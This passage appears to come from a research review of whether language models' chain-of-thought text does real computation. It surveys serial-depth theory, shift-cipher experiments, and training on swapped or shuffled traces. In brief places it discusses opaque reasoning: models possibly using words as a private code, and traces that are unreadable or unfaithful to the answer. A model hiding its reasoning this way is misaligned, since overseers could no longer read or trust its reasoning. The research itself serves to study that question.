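The total is 9. Adding four numbers takes two steps because each gate adds only two numbers. Adding T numbers takes about log₂ T steps, which is where the logarithm in the Gemma formula comes from.

If a task needs a longer chain of dependent operations than the bound allows, the model has to write something down or fail. But the bounds are so high that they rarely make this necessary. In the cup problem, for example, a rearrangement of five cups can be written as a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones. Merging two of these grids takes one multiplication and a sum of five products, for a total depth of 4. Merging 1,024 swaps in ten rounds therefore takes a depth of 40, while even the smallest Gemma model has a bound of 4,490.

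Models learn to do much less in one pass. He, Fan and colleagues (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026) trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem in which every move amounts to an even number of swaps, leaving 60 possible orders. Without written steps, two-layer models kept track for about 8 moves, four-layer models for about 30, and eight-layer models for about 110.

Opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing designs. If a model passes along uninterpretable hidden states instead of tokens, its depth is that of an ordinary transformer times the number of hidden steps. If it can also store these states in permanent memory and work on them again later, the model's size and the length of the text no longer bound its depth.

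All of this depends on marking tokens as interpretable. If an ordinary transformer used its words as a private code, as Levy and colleagues think possible, it would have far more opaque depth than calculated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that "interpretable" has no clean definition. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, and considering how strongly training has pushed the text toward human language.

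### How imitation can compute

A model with all the depth it needs could still benefit from writing out steps, because its training data leave out some connections between facts. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) observe in *Why think step by step?* that a document usually covers a few closely related things. A page about France gives its capital, and a page about Paris describes its climate, but few pages describe the climate of France's capital in those words. A model that first writes that the capital is Paris can then use what it learned from pages about Paris.

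Suppose a model learns about towns from two kinds of documents. Some mention whether a town is on the coast and whether it has a harbor. Others mention whether it has a harbor and whether it has a fish market. No document mentions the coast and a fish market together. Suppose also that 90% of coastal towns have a harbor, that 80% of towns with a harbor have a fish market, and that 10% of towns without one do. If being on the coast affects fish markets only through harbors, the share of coastal towns with a fish market is

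P(market | coast) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

If the model is asked directly whether a coastal town has a fish market, it has no information linking the two. A model that ignores the coast would give the share of all towns that have a fish market, which is 48.5% if half of all towns are coastal and 20% of inland towns have a harbor. But the model can also first write whether the town has a harbor. It will write that there is one 90% of the time, and then give a probability of 80% for the market. The rest of the time it will write that there is none, and give 10%. One sample can be misleading, but the average over many samples is 73%.

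Every step in this example is imitation, since the model mentions a harbor because harbors tend to follow coasts in its training data, and nothing in its training rewarded it for answering the question about coasts and markets. The harbor step is still useful computation, because without it the answer goes back to 48.5%.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a general version for variables arranged in a chain, each depending only on the one before it, when the training data contain only neighboring pairs. They also assume that the training objective moves every learned probability part of the way toward an even split. Going through the intermediate variables then gives a less biased estimate than answering directly. In the town example, if each probability moves a tenth of the way, the three learned links become 0.86, 0.77 and 0.14. The chain then gives 0.68, while a direct answer gives 0.5. The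 theorem predicts an even split for pairs that never appeared together in training. Real transformers tend to give the overall frequency instead, and the theorem doesn't explain why.

They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 connected variables, showing only a neighborhood of variables at a time and never showing some strongly related pairs together. The models estimated the probabilities for these pairs much better when they wrote out other variables first, and it helped about equally whether the researchers or the models chose those variables. Writing out the same number of irrelevant variables didn't help, which counts against the idea that additional computation alone explains the benefit. Intermediate steps also hardly helped when the training data showed nearly all the variables together, and models didn't need them for related pairs they had often seen together.

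The models that chose their own variables often wrote far more of them than necessary, and text length had little to do with accuracy. Much of the text therefore probably did no useful computation, even in this clean setting where writing it helps.

These worlds are far simpler than what people discuss in English. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for prompts with worked examples. In one of their prompts, the hidden task is to double a country's telephone code. GPT-3.5 answered correctly for Japan (81, so 162) when the examples included the code as an intermediate step, but not when they gave only the doubled numbers. Hu and colleagues prove that a model trained only to predict the next step approximates a Bayesian estimate, which weighs the possible tasks by how well they fit the examples.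 The error from misjudging the task shrinks exponentially as the number of examples grows.

The proof assumes that the training data came from the same kind of process as the prompt, which Hu and colleagues accept may not be true of commercial models. In their theory, including the steps is on average at least as good as leaving them out, but it can be worse for a particular task if the steps contain too little information about the answer.

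### From what tokens could do to what they do

Most of the theorems above show only that some setting of a transformer's weights would let it use its tokens in a certain way, and training may never find that setting. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, warns that such results don't establish what a trained model has learned, and that a model's failure at a task doesn't prove its architecture is incapable of it.

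Experiments by He and colleagues illustrate both parts of this warning. A shallow circuit can perfectly solve one of their tracking problems, but their models without written steps got only a quarter of the answers right on long inputs, because training didn't produce that circuit. They also trained models to write the order only once every few moves, and these models did no better than chance. Lack of depth can't explain that failure if a four-layer model can follow about 30 moves in a single pass.

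The same paper does contain theorems about every trained transformer, however its training went. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any shallow circuit of a given depth and size can reach. If someone replaces a model's reasoning with text that doesn't depend on what the model wrote, the accuracy can't exceed the ceiling:

accuracy with replaced text ≤ ceiling

Anything a model scores above the ceiling must therefore come from the content of its reasoning. Filler such as dots makes the computation wider but not deeper, so it can't help here. For long inputs, the ceiling for the version of the cup problem with 60 orders is about 1/60, or 1.7%, the same as guessing. This again assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, since otherwise a shallow circuit could solve the problem. The small models of He and colleagues solved it every time for up to 128 moves when they wrote out their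 steps. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced those steps, the models scored between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained further with rewards only for correct answers scored 71% to 80% with their own text and under 2% without it.

He and colleagues also prove that a shallow program can't produce convincing copies of such reasoning. The distribution of its texts must differ from the model's by at least as much as the model exceeds the ceiling, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On a problem like the cups, this rules out text that only looks like a derivation, but the text could still be mostly padding, because the whole difference could lie in the few tokens that hold results.

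The theorems are harder to apply to larger models. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the problem with 60 orders as a story about turning an object. The model got 62% right with 4 moves and 29% with 8. With filler or no reasoning, none of the Qwen3 models they tested got more than 3%. These models clearly depended on their reasoning text, but the theorem can't explain why, because one pass can in principle handle four moves. The models also did just as badly without reasoning on versions of the task that shallow circuits can solve.

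Nobody knows how much ordinary mathematics a transformer can do without reasoning text. Replacing the reasoning with filler lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems by 82 percentage points, so this model needed its text to answer them. Nobody can yet determine from theory how much of that loss is unavoidable for a transformer of its size and how much comes from the way this one learned to solve problems.

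## Tests in which the right answer is a likely or an unlikely string

Models do some tasks, such as decoding a shift cipher, much better with written steps, even though in theory they don't need any. A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places forward in the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns "cat" into "fdw". To decode the message, you move every letter back. No letter depends on the others, so a transformer could in principle decode a whole word in one pass.

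The cipher is useful for studying imitation because the answer can be any string, and the procedure for recovering "mariner" is the same as for recovering "xcbrouw". If a model does better on "mariner", the most likely reason is that "mariner" is more probable as text, since the procedure is equally difficult for both.

### Why a likely answer is easier

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, predicted this effect from the way models learn. A model looks for an output that is probable given the input, and by Bayes' rule

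P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. For a cipher, the first factor should be 1 for the correct answer and 0 for every other, and then the second wouldn't matter. But a model only estimates the fit, and its estimates are rarely exactly 0.

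Suppose the correct answer is the nonsense word "staz". A model rates the fit of "staz" at 0.98 and the fit of "stay" at 0.01, but it also weights each word by how common it is, and "stay" is 1,000 times as common. "Stay" then scores 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and "staz" scores 0.98 × 1 = 0.98, so the wrong answer scores about ten times as high. The same weighting helps when the correct answer is "stay".

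McCoy and colleagues mostly asked models to answer without reasoning text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of coded messages when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words. They also replaced one word in ordinary sentences with a less expected word that was still grammatical. One message decoded to a sentence about names that "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted".

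The same tendency appears in counting. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters, but 17% of the time when there were 29, presumably because people write the number 30 more often than 29.

Accuracy also depends on how common the task is. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions, so it appears over 100 times as often in web text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right at shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common, and under 3% at every other shift.

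### The shift-cipher study

Those results concern answers that a model gives at once. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested models that write out their steps. They used three strong models of the time, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B, and analyzed GPT-4 in most detail.

Prabhakar and colleagues built seven-letter strings by joining a three-letter token to a four-letter one, so that every string was two tokens long. They sorted the strings into five bins by the log probability that GPT-2, an older model, assigned to each as the end of a sentence beginning "The word is". The bin of most likely strings contained words such as "mariner", "shrines" and "paywall", and the bin of least likely strings contained ones such as "xcbrouw" and "levjspx". With 100 strings per bin and all 25 possible shifts, there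 were 12,500 problems.

They wrote four prompts, each with one solved example:

- The standard prompt showed that "fgnl" decodes to "stay" at a shift of 13, with no steps.
- The letter prompt decoded the same word one letter at a time (f to s, g to t, n to a, l to y) and then put the letters together.
- The arithmetic prompt turned each letter into a number, subtracted the shift and turned the result back into a letter. With a = 0, f is 5, and 5 − 13 = −8, which wraps around to 18, or s.
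- The number prompt dropped the alphabet altogether and asked for the same operation on sequences such as 5, 6, 13, 11.

GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts with the standard prompt, averaged 32% with the letter prompt, and was nearly perfect with the number prompt. It could therefore do the underlying arithmetic, and something about letters and words lowered its scores with the other two prompts.

Prabhakar and colleagues had worked out in advance how accuracy should vary under four kinds of reasoning:

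| Kind of reasoning | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| Symbolic: exact rules, applied without error | 100% at every shift and for every string |
| Noisy: the same rules, with some chance of a slip at each move | Falls as the number of moves grows |
| Memorization: recall of tasks seen in training | High at common shifts, above all 13 |
| Probabilistic: choosing the likeliest output given the input | Higher for likely strings |

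A model can combine several of these, and GPT-4 showed signs of all except the symbolic kind. Its accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered toward 25. That fits noisy reasoning in which the model can move letters either forward or backward. Moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward 1, so a shift of n takes only min(n, 26 − n) moves, which is highest at 13. Noisy reasoning alone would therefore make accuracy lowest at 13, but accuracy spiked there, as it would if GPT-4 had partly memorized that cipher. The spike also appeared with the arithmetic prompt, although subtracting 13 is no easier than subtracting 12.

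At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 26% of the least likely strings and 70% of the most likely. At a shift of 4, which is rare on the web, it decoded 8% and 53%, respectively. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

Some of the noise came from mixing up the two directions. At a shift of 20, "s" becomes "m", and a decoder can recover "s" by moving 20 places back or 6 forward. GPT-4 sometimes went 6 places back instead and wrote "g".

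To separate the influences, Prabhakar and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to whether each answer was correct:

log(odds of a correct answer) = b₀ + b₁·(log probability of the coded input) + b₂·(log probability of the answer) + b₃·(frequency of the shift) + b₄·n + b₅·min(n, 26 − n)

Every term except the probability of the coded input had a statistically significant effect (p < 10⁻¹⁵). With thousands of trials, even a small effect can produce p-values that low, so the gap between 26% and 70% is more informative. The frequencies came from a public collection of web text, on the assumption that GPT-4's training data were similar.

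### Written letters against final answers

The letter prompt makes it possible to compare what GPT-4 wrote in its steps with what it finally answered. If the steps give S, T, A, Z, the answer should be "staz", and any other answer is an override. Prabhakar and colleagues counted these cases for 100 likely and 100 unlikely strings at two shifts. They report the counts as shares of all 100, but dividing by the number of right or wrong chains of letters makes the pattern much clearer:

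| Strings | Wrong letters, but right answer | Right letters, but wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shift 4, likely | 34 of 74 (46%) | 7 of 26 (27%) |
| Shift 4, unlikely | 1 of 79 (1%) | 14 of 21 (67%) |
| Shift 13, likely | 55 of 84 (65%) | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Shift 13, unlikely | 19 of 84 (23%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |

GPT-4 often reached the correct answer despite a mistake in its letters when that answer was a likely word, but when the correct answer was nonsense, it usually gave a different answer even if all its letters were right. The percentages in the second column are rough because each is based on only 16 to 26 cases, but the differences are large.

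Whether GPT-4 wrote the letters correctly hardly depended on how likely the string was. At a shift of 4, it wrote all seven correctly for 26% of likely strings and 21% of unlikely ones, but its final answers were correct for 53% and 8%. At a shift of 13, it wrote all seven correctly for 16% of each, but its final answers were correct for 70% and 26%. At these two shifts, nearly all of the effect of probability therefore arose when GPT-4 turned its letters into a word.

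(Prabhakar and colleagues write that GPT-4's answers were generally less accurate than its letters. In these four groups that was true only of unlikely strings at a shift of 4.)

A corrected answer may still depend on the written text. A chain counts as wrong if a single letter is wrong, so one that produces "marinor" is wrong even though six of the seven letters are right. A model that then answers "mariner" has used its written steps much as a spell-checker uses a misspelled word.

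Spelling correction can't explain the 19 unlikely strings that GPT-4 got right at a shift of 13 after writing wrong letters, because strings like "xcbrouw" aren't words. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could also decode this very common cipher directly, and that it weighed the direct answer against the letters it had written. It probably couldn't do this at a shift of 4, where only 1 of 79 wrong chains led to the right answer. Some of the letters at a shift of 13 may therefore have contributed little, because GPT-4 could have found the answer without them.

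### Asterisks in place of letters

GPT-4 might have benefited from the additional forward passes rather than from the letters. To test this, Prabhakar and colleagues kept the format of the letter prompt but had GPT-4 write an asterisk in place of each decoded letter. In one version, the solved example contained only asterisks. In another, the example showed all the letters and then repeated the steps with asterisks, and the instructions told GPT-4 to think about the correct letter without writing it down.

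In both versions, accuracy fell to about the same level as with the standard prompt. GPT-4 often answered with probable words loosely related to the topic, such as "encryption", "decoded", "Javascript" and "Instagram". In terms of Bayes' rule, it no longer had evidence about which answer fitted the message, so its answers depended on how likely they were as text.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 used the letters it had written to assemble the answer, and against the explanation that extra computation alone produced the benefit. The unfamiliar format could have caused some of the drop in performance, though it would be odd for it to remove exactly the whole benefit. Prabhakar and colleagues also note that models can be trained to compute while they output filler tokens.

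They also put errors in the solved example. In some prompts they replaced its decoded letters with random ones, and in others they described a shift of 13 but demonstrated a shift of 14. GPT-4 did about as well as before. It evidently took the layout from the example and worked out the letters from what it had learned in training. This is consistent with the result for asterisks, because the errors were in the example and GPT-4 still wrote out the letters it needed for its answer.

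The study supports both sides. Writing out the letters raised GPT-4's accuracy from almost nothing to 32%, and hiding them reversed the gain, so the model was using the letters to reach its answer. But in many cases GPT-4 also replaced correct letters with a likelier word, as expected from imitation. The two results would be consistent if the model combines both sources, treating its letters as evidence and the likelihood of the answer as a prior, which is roughly the weak form of the imitation hypothesis. The study is less informative about padding, because each step in this task supplies one-seventh of the answer and hardly anything can be left out.

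### What happened with reasoning models

GPT-4 wrote its steps because a prompt told it to. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers whether or not they are likely text, so one might expect it to weaken a model's bias toward likely text.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* reports how a preview version of o1 did on several of the original tests. On shift ciphers, o1 decoded 47% of the least likely messages and 92% of the most likely. GPT-4, answering without reasoning text, decoded 13% and 51%. The gap grew from 38 to 45 percentage points but shrank as a ratio, since GPT-4 was about four times as accurate on the most likely messages as on the least likely, and o1 about twice. o1 was much better overall but still clearly sensitive to probability. The same was true of decoding Pig Latin, reversing lists of words, and swapping articles with the words before them.

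o1 also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely, in all four tasks. Outsiders can only count these tokens, so they can't compare o1's written steps with its answers as Prabhakar and colleagues did for GPT-4. McCoy and his co-authors suggest two places where the pull could enter. It could affect the words o1 writes in its reasoning, or o1 could be choosing between several lines of reasoning and favoring those that end in a plausible-looking answer.

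The effect of task frequency had weakened more. o1 scored about the same on common and rare versions of five tasks, such as making acronyms from the first or second letters of words. Differences reappeared on harder problems. o1 was better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse when all the words began with "i", and better at shift ciphers with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the answers were less likely.

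Open reasoning models offer a clue about why unlikely answers take longer. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) gave Alibaba's QwQ-32B coded messages that decoded to nonsense words. The model generated repeated doubts about its results because they looked wrong, and it often ran out of tokens before answering. The limit was only 1,024 tokens, so its score of zero mostly reflects the length of these doubts. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text included the same doubt, that the result "does not make sense in English", but the model solved the one message they gave it to decode.

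R1 then failed in all five attempts to encode the same two nonsense words, for which the correct answer was "udnler coptzh". Four attempts swapped two neighboring letters and the other had one wrong letter, although Musawi and Lu say its intermediate steps were correct. None of these errors produced a real word, so a pull toward familiar English can't explain them. Simple copying mistakes can also make an answer differ from the written steps.

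Musawi and Lu found a clearer override in GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model but wrote out every letter when decoding. For one message it correctly wrote r, a, k, i, b, o and then gave the word as "ranker". With 25 messages of each kind per shift, its accuracy was:

| Decoded text | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English phrases | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

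They attribute the gap to memorization of how particular English words look in code. That is plausible for a shift of 3, the cipher named after Julius Caesar, but less so for shifts of 6 and 9, where the gap is still about 40 points. A preference for likely words explains both the gap at all three shifts and "ranker".

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scored how far the tokens in reasoning text reflect memorization. Correct solutions scored slightly higher than wrong ones on common versions of tasks (0.392 against 0.356), but wrong solutions scored higher on rare versions (0.468 against 0.443). The differences are small, but they are in the direction the cipher results would suggest, with familiar patterns helping on familiar problems and hurting on unfamiliar ones.

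Newer reasoning models still sometimes write correct reasoning and then give a different answer, though likely text isn't always the cause. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined multiple-choice questions on which a user pressed for a wrong option. In some cases the reasoning text reached the correct option, but the model's final reply gave a wrong one. In 84% of these cases, the correct letter was still the most probable answer directly after the reasoning text, so the answer changed while the model was writing the final reply. The paper points to competition from the letter the user had suggested.

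Later tests on stronger models have mostly left out unlikely answers, so it is hard to say whether the probability effect has continued to shrink since o1. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused the seven-letter strings of Prabhakar and colleagues at all 25 shifts, but only those in the most likely of the five bins. With a simple step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o decoded 79.5% of them, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini decoded 98.4% at its highest reasoning setting. o3-mini could clearly carry out the procedure on likely strings, but its accuracy on unlikely ones such as "xcbrouw" is unknown.

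Letter counting has also become too easy to reveal much. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models together got 80.3% of answers right with reasoning switched off and 99.3% with it set to high. Two Claude models made no mistakes in either condition. The test didn't compare likely with unlikely answers, and the high setting would leave almost no errors to compare.

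A model that always answers correctly can't show a probability effect in its accuracy, but it may show one in how much it writes. o1 made acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, and it used far more tokens on the second-letter task.

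## Models trained on wrong or irrelevant reasoning

In the cipher tests, GPT-4 coped with errors in its solved example because it could rely on what it had learned in training. Researchers can prevent this by putting the errors into the training data. If a model trained only on reasoning unrelated to the problem still solves more problems than a model trained only on answers without reasoning, its advantage can't come from the meaning of the reasoning.

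Two recent studies ran this comparison on tasks simple enough for a program to check every step. Irrelevant reasoning helped a lot in one and hurt slightly in the other.

### Search traces in mazes

*Beyond Semantics*, by Karthik Valmeekam, Vardhan Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's group, uses mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A model reads the positions of the walls, the start and the goal. It must then write a plan, a list of moves that leads to the goal without hitting a wall.

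The reasoning text is a record of A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an "open list" of cells that it has found but not yet explored. For each cell it stores the number of steps from the start, g, and an estimate of the distance to the goal, h, which is the number of columns plus the number of rows still to cross. It always explores the cell with the lowest g + h next, moves that cell to a "closed list", and adds the free cells around it to the open list. If the start is (1,3), the goal is (2,5), and only two of the start's neighbors are free, the trace begins like this:

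```
create 1 3 c0 c3
close 1 3 c0 c3
create 1 4 c1 c2
create 2 3 c1 c2
```

The last line adds cell (2,3), which is 1 step from the start and an estimated 2 from the goal.

A program checks each trace by replaying it. It rejects a trace that enters a wall, adds a cell that isn't next to the one just explored, or closes a cell that was never on the open list. It also rejects a trace if the plan that follows differs from the path the search found.

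Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model with a small Qwen architecture, about 380 million parameters, from random weights on 500,000 mazes, so they knew everything it could have learned from. They built the mazes with Wilson's algorithm, which produces corridors without loops. After training on correct traces, the model solved 79.9% of new Wilson mazes, and its trace was valid in 97.7% of those cases.

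Valid traces became rarer on harder mazes. In another experiment, the model learned from 50,000 mazes whose traces were 1,000 to 3,500 tokens long. On new mazes in that range, it got 67.8% of plans right, and 87.9% of the right plans had valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it got only 16.2% of plans right, and 51.8% of those had valid traces. If the model had learned A* as a general procedure, the share of valid traces would not have fallen so quickly.

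### Traces from other mazes

The researchers then made a "swapped" training set. It kept the mazes and their correct plans but paired each maze with a trace from a different maze that had a different start and goal. A model trained on this set wrote traces that looked like A* traces but were never valid. In most of them, the first mistake was closing a cell that wasn't on the open list or walking into a wall, as one would expect from a search of a different maze.

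This model solved 83.3% of new Wilson mazes, slightly more than the model trained on correct traces. A model trained on plans alone solved 10.0%.

The researchers also tested the models out of distribution, on mazes unlike those in training. Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search also produce mazes without loops. A "drunkard's walk" produces caves with open chambers, and the last type has randomly placed walls. The table gives the percentage of correct plans.

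| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, no trace | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

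Models trained on Wilson mazes did about as well with swapped traces as with correct ones, and models trained on random walls did much better with swapped traces. The random-wall result held up when the researchers repeated the training from different starting weights, with models scoring 86.8% on random walls after training on swapped traces and 64.9% after training on correct ones.

In the swapped training set, the trace contains no information about the maze it accompanies, so a model that has learned this set well must work out the plan from the description of the maze. A network of this size can therefore solve most of these mazes without a written search. The model trained on correct traces may still have learned to depend on its own traces. To find out, researchers would have to swap the trace at test time in a trained model.

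### Partly swapped traces and rewards for correct plans

Swapping only some of the traces lowered accuracy, which would be unexpected if their content didn't matter. With 50,000 Wilson mazes, accuracy was 64.7% when a quarter of the traces were swapped, 61.8% with half and 60.0% with three quarters. With all of them swapped, it was at least as high as with correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude from this U-shaped curve that traces have to be consistent rather than correct.

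A study of much smaller models suggests how the dip could arise. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained three-layer transformers on lines such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, where arithmetic wraps around at 97. In some training lines, they replaced the intermediate result, here 18, with a random number. They then changed the intermediate result in the trained model's output to see whether the answer changed to match.

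When few lines were corrupted, the answer followed the written step. Above a certain level of corruption, the model calculated the answer from the original question and ignored the step. In between, it went through a phase during training when it used both the question and the step and became less certain of its answers. A maze model trained on partly swapped traces could similarly end up between using its trace and ignoring it, but nobody has tested this.

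The maze models then went through the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for R1, with rewards for correct plans. Accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 83.3% to 99.5% for the Wilson model trained on swapped traces, which produced no valid traces at any point. For the Wilson model trained on correct traces, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of valid traces among its correct plans barely changed. For the model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces, accuracy on random-wall mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

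Rewarding the plan therefore did not fix the traces, and in one model it made them worse. But an invalid trace can still be useful. Once reinforcement learning begins, the model is no longer trained to imitate traces unrelated to the maze, and it could start to store information about the real maze in lines that make no sense as A* steps. The checker would count such a trace as invalid, so its scores of zero don't show that the traces are useless.

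### Trace length and difficulty

People often take a long reasoning text as a sign that a model is working hard on a hard problem. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) compared the length of a model's traces in the maze task with the number of operations A* needs. The model was trained on correct traces of Wilson mazes.

The model solved 5 of 100 grids that had no obstacles. On some of the easiest, it wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without giving a solution. On mazes with random walls, the correlation between the length of the model's traces and the length of the A* traces was 0.02. On Wilson mazes, the rank correlation was 0.98, so the model almost always wrote longer traces for mazes that needed more search.

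Palod and colleagues argue that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, and that the match between length and difficulty on Wilson mazes is approximate recall. The results out of distribution are good evidence that a trace can be long just because the model is failing to solve the problem. They are weaker evidence about problems a model can solve, because this one solved none of the mazes with random walls. On the mazes it could solve, length followed difficulty closely. We would expect this from a model that copies A* successfully, whether we call the copying recall or computation.

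A model can also learn to adjust the length of its reasoning. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and wrote least on easy questions and most on hard ones. But the paper defines hard questions as those that both its own model and an older one got wrong, so the model wrote most on questions it failed to answer correctly.

### Arithmetic that a program can check

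The second study moved the swapping experiment to word problems, where each step needs the result of earlier ones. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, a team that includes Kambhampati and Palod, used iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school problems. In one of its problems:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine).
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
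- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 23 counts as 0 and 24 as 1. The reference trace gives 18 as the number of ilea and 3 + 18 = 21 as the number of manatees, which is also the number of salivary glands. Each manatee then has 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which wraps around to 16. A salt marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which wraps around to 14. The solution takes five operations and doesn't need the number of walruses.

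The checking program tests whether each step uses the quantities the problem prescribes, whether those quantities have already been defined, and whether the arithmetic is right. The trace must also end with the quantity in the question.

Puduppully and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems of up to 23. They tried correct traces, swapped traces and "shuffled" traces, in which the tokens of the first few sentences are in random order and the rest is intact. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by number of operations.

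| Training traces | Up to 15 | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

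Always answering 0 gets about 15% of problems right, because a single zero in a chain of multiplications makes the result zero. The swapped model's 17.4% on the hardest problems therefore shows almost no skill.

Its 81.7% in the first column comes mostly from short problems. In one, a bass has 11 of a certain bone and a shark has as many as the bass. The model wrote a trace about canned peas and chicken wings in which every quantity was 0, then correctly answered 11. It solved nearly every problem of up to four operations in this way. On problems with ten operations it scored 36.6%, compared with 58.2% for the model without traces and 100% for the model with correct traces.

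A swapped trace gives the model additional forward passes, yet here the model did worse with one than with no trace. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra computation alone makes reasoning text useful. Giving each swapped trace the same number of operations as the correct one would hardly have changed the results.

### Scrambled sentences that still hold results

The shuffled traces are a better example of useful text that nobody can follow. None of them passed the checker, but the model trained with 10% of sentences shuffled did as well as the model trained on correct traces. With 30% shuffled, the model still solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model trained without traces.

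Shuffling keeps the names and numbers, and the models evidently learned to look them up. One output from the 30% model begins with a jumble of equals signs, numbers and fragments of supermarket names. The first readable sentence then uses a quantity B with the value 13, which the readable part never defined. A later sentence takes the value 22 from the jumble in the same way. Both values are correct, and so is the final answer.

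A mistake in another output shows the same dependence. The model needed the number 19 from its jumbled text but used 5, which belonged to a different quantity. Every later step was arithmetically correct, but the error made the final answer wrong. In these examples, the text stores results without being a readable derivation, as Levy and colleagues' State over Tokens account predicts, though they are only single examples.

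Shuffling more of the trace eventually eliminated the benefit. The lowest scores in the table overstate this effect, because models trained with at least three quarters of the sentences shuffled usually didn't finish writing on the harder problems.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

Even the model trained only on correct traces wrote more invalid ones as the problems got harder. Among its correct answers, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. Doubling the length of training made little difference. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by comparing the trace with the problem.

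These figures show that a correct answer does not prove that the derivation was correct. They are weaker evidence that the model ignores what it writes, because the answers came out right mostly by coincidence. At 23 operations, 377 of the 750 invalid traces failed because a step used the wrong quantity. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to have the right value. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. Such coincidences are common when all numbers lie between 0 and 22 and many of them are 0.

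On the same 4,096 problems, 94% of the valid traces still led to the correct answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones.

Puduppully and colleagues also found a clear case of imitation in models trained on iGSM. When every training trace calculated all the quantities in the problem, the model did so too, and its traces for 15-operation problems contained 2.5 unneeded quantities on average. Earlier researchers had noticed that models calculated only the quantities a question needs and took this as a sign of planning, but the training traces for those models had contained only the needed quantities.

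A further test changed only the question in each problem. In training, the question had always been about the last quantity in the chain of dependencies. When asked about another quantity, a model trained on minimal traces sometimes calculated parts of the chain that it didn't need. Among correctly answered problems with more irrelevant facts than usual, the share with such steps rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The model wrote these decorative steps because its training traces had always led to the end of the chain.

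### Why the two studies clash

Training on irrelevant traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10.0% to 83.3% but lowered it on arithmetic problems from 87.6% to 81.7%. Neither study tested why, though several explanations are possible.

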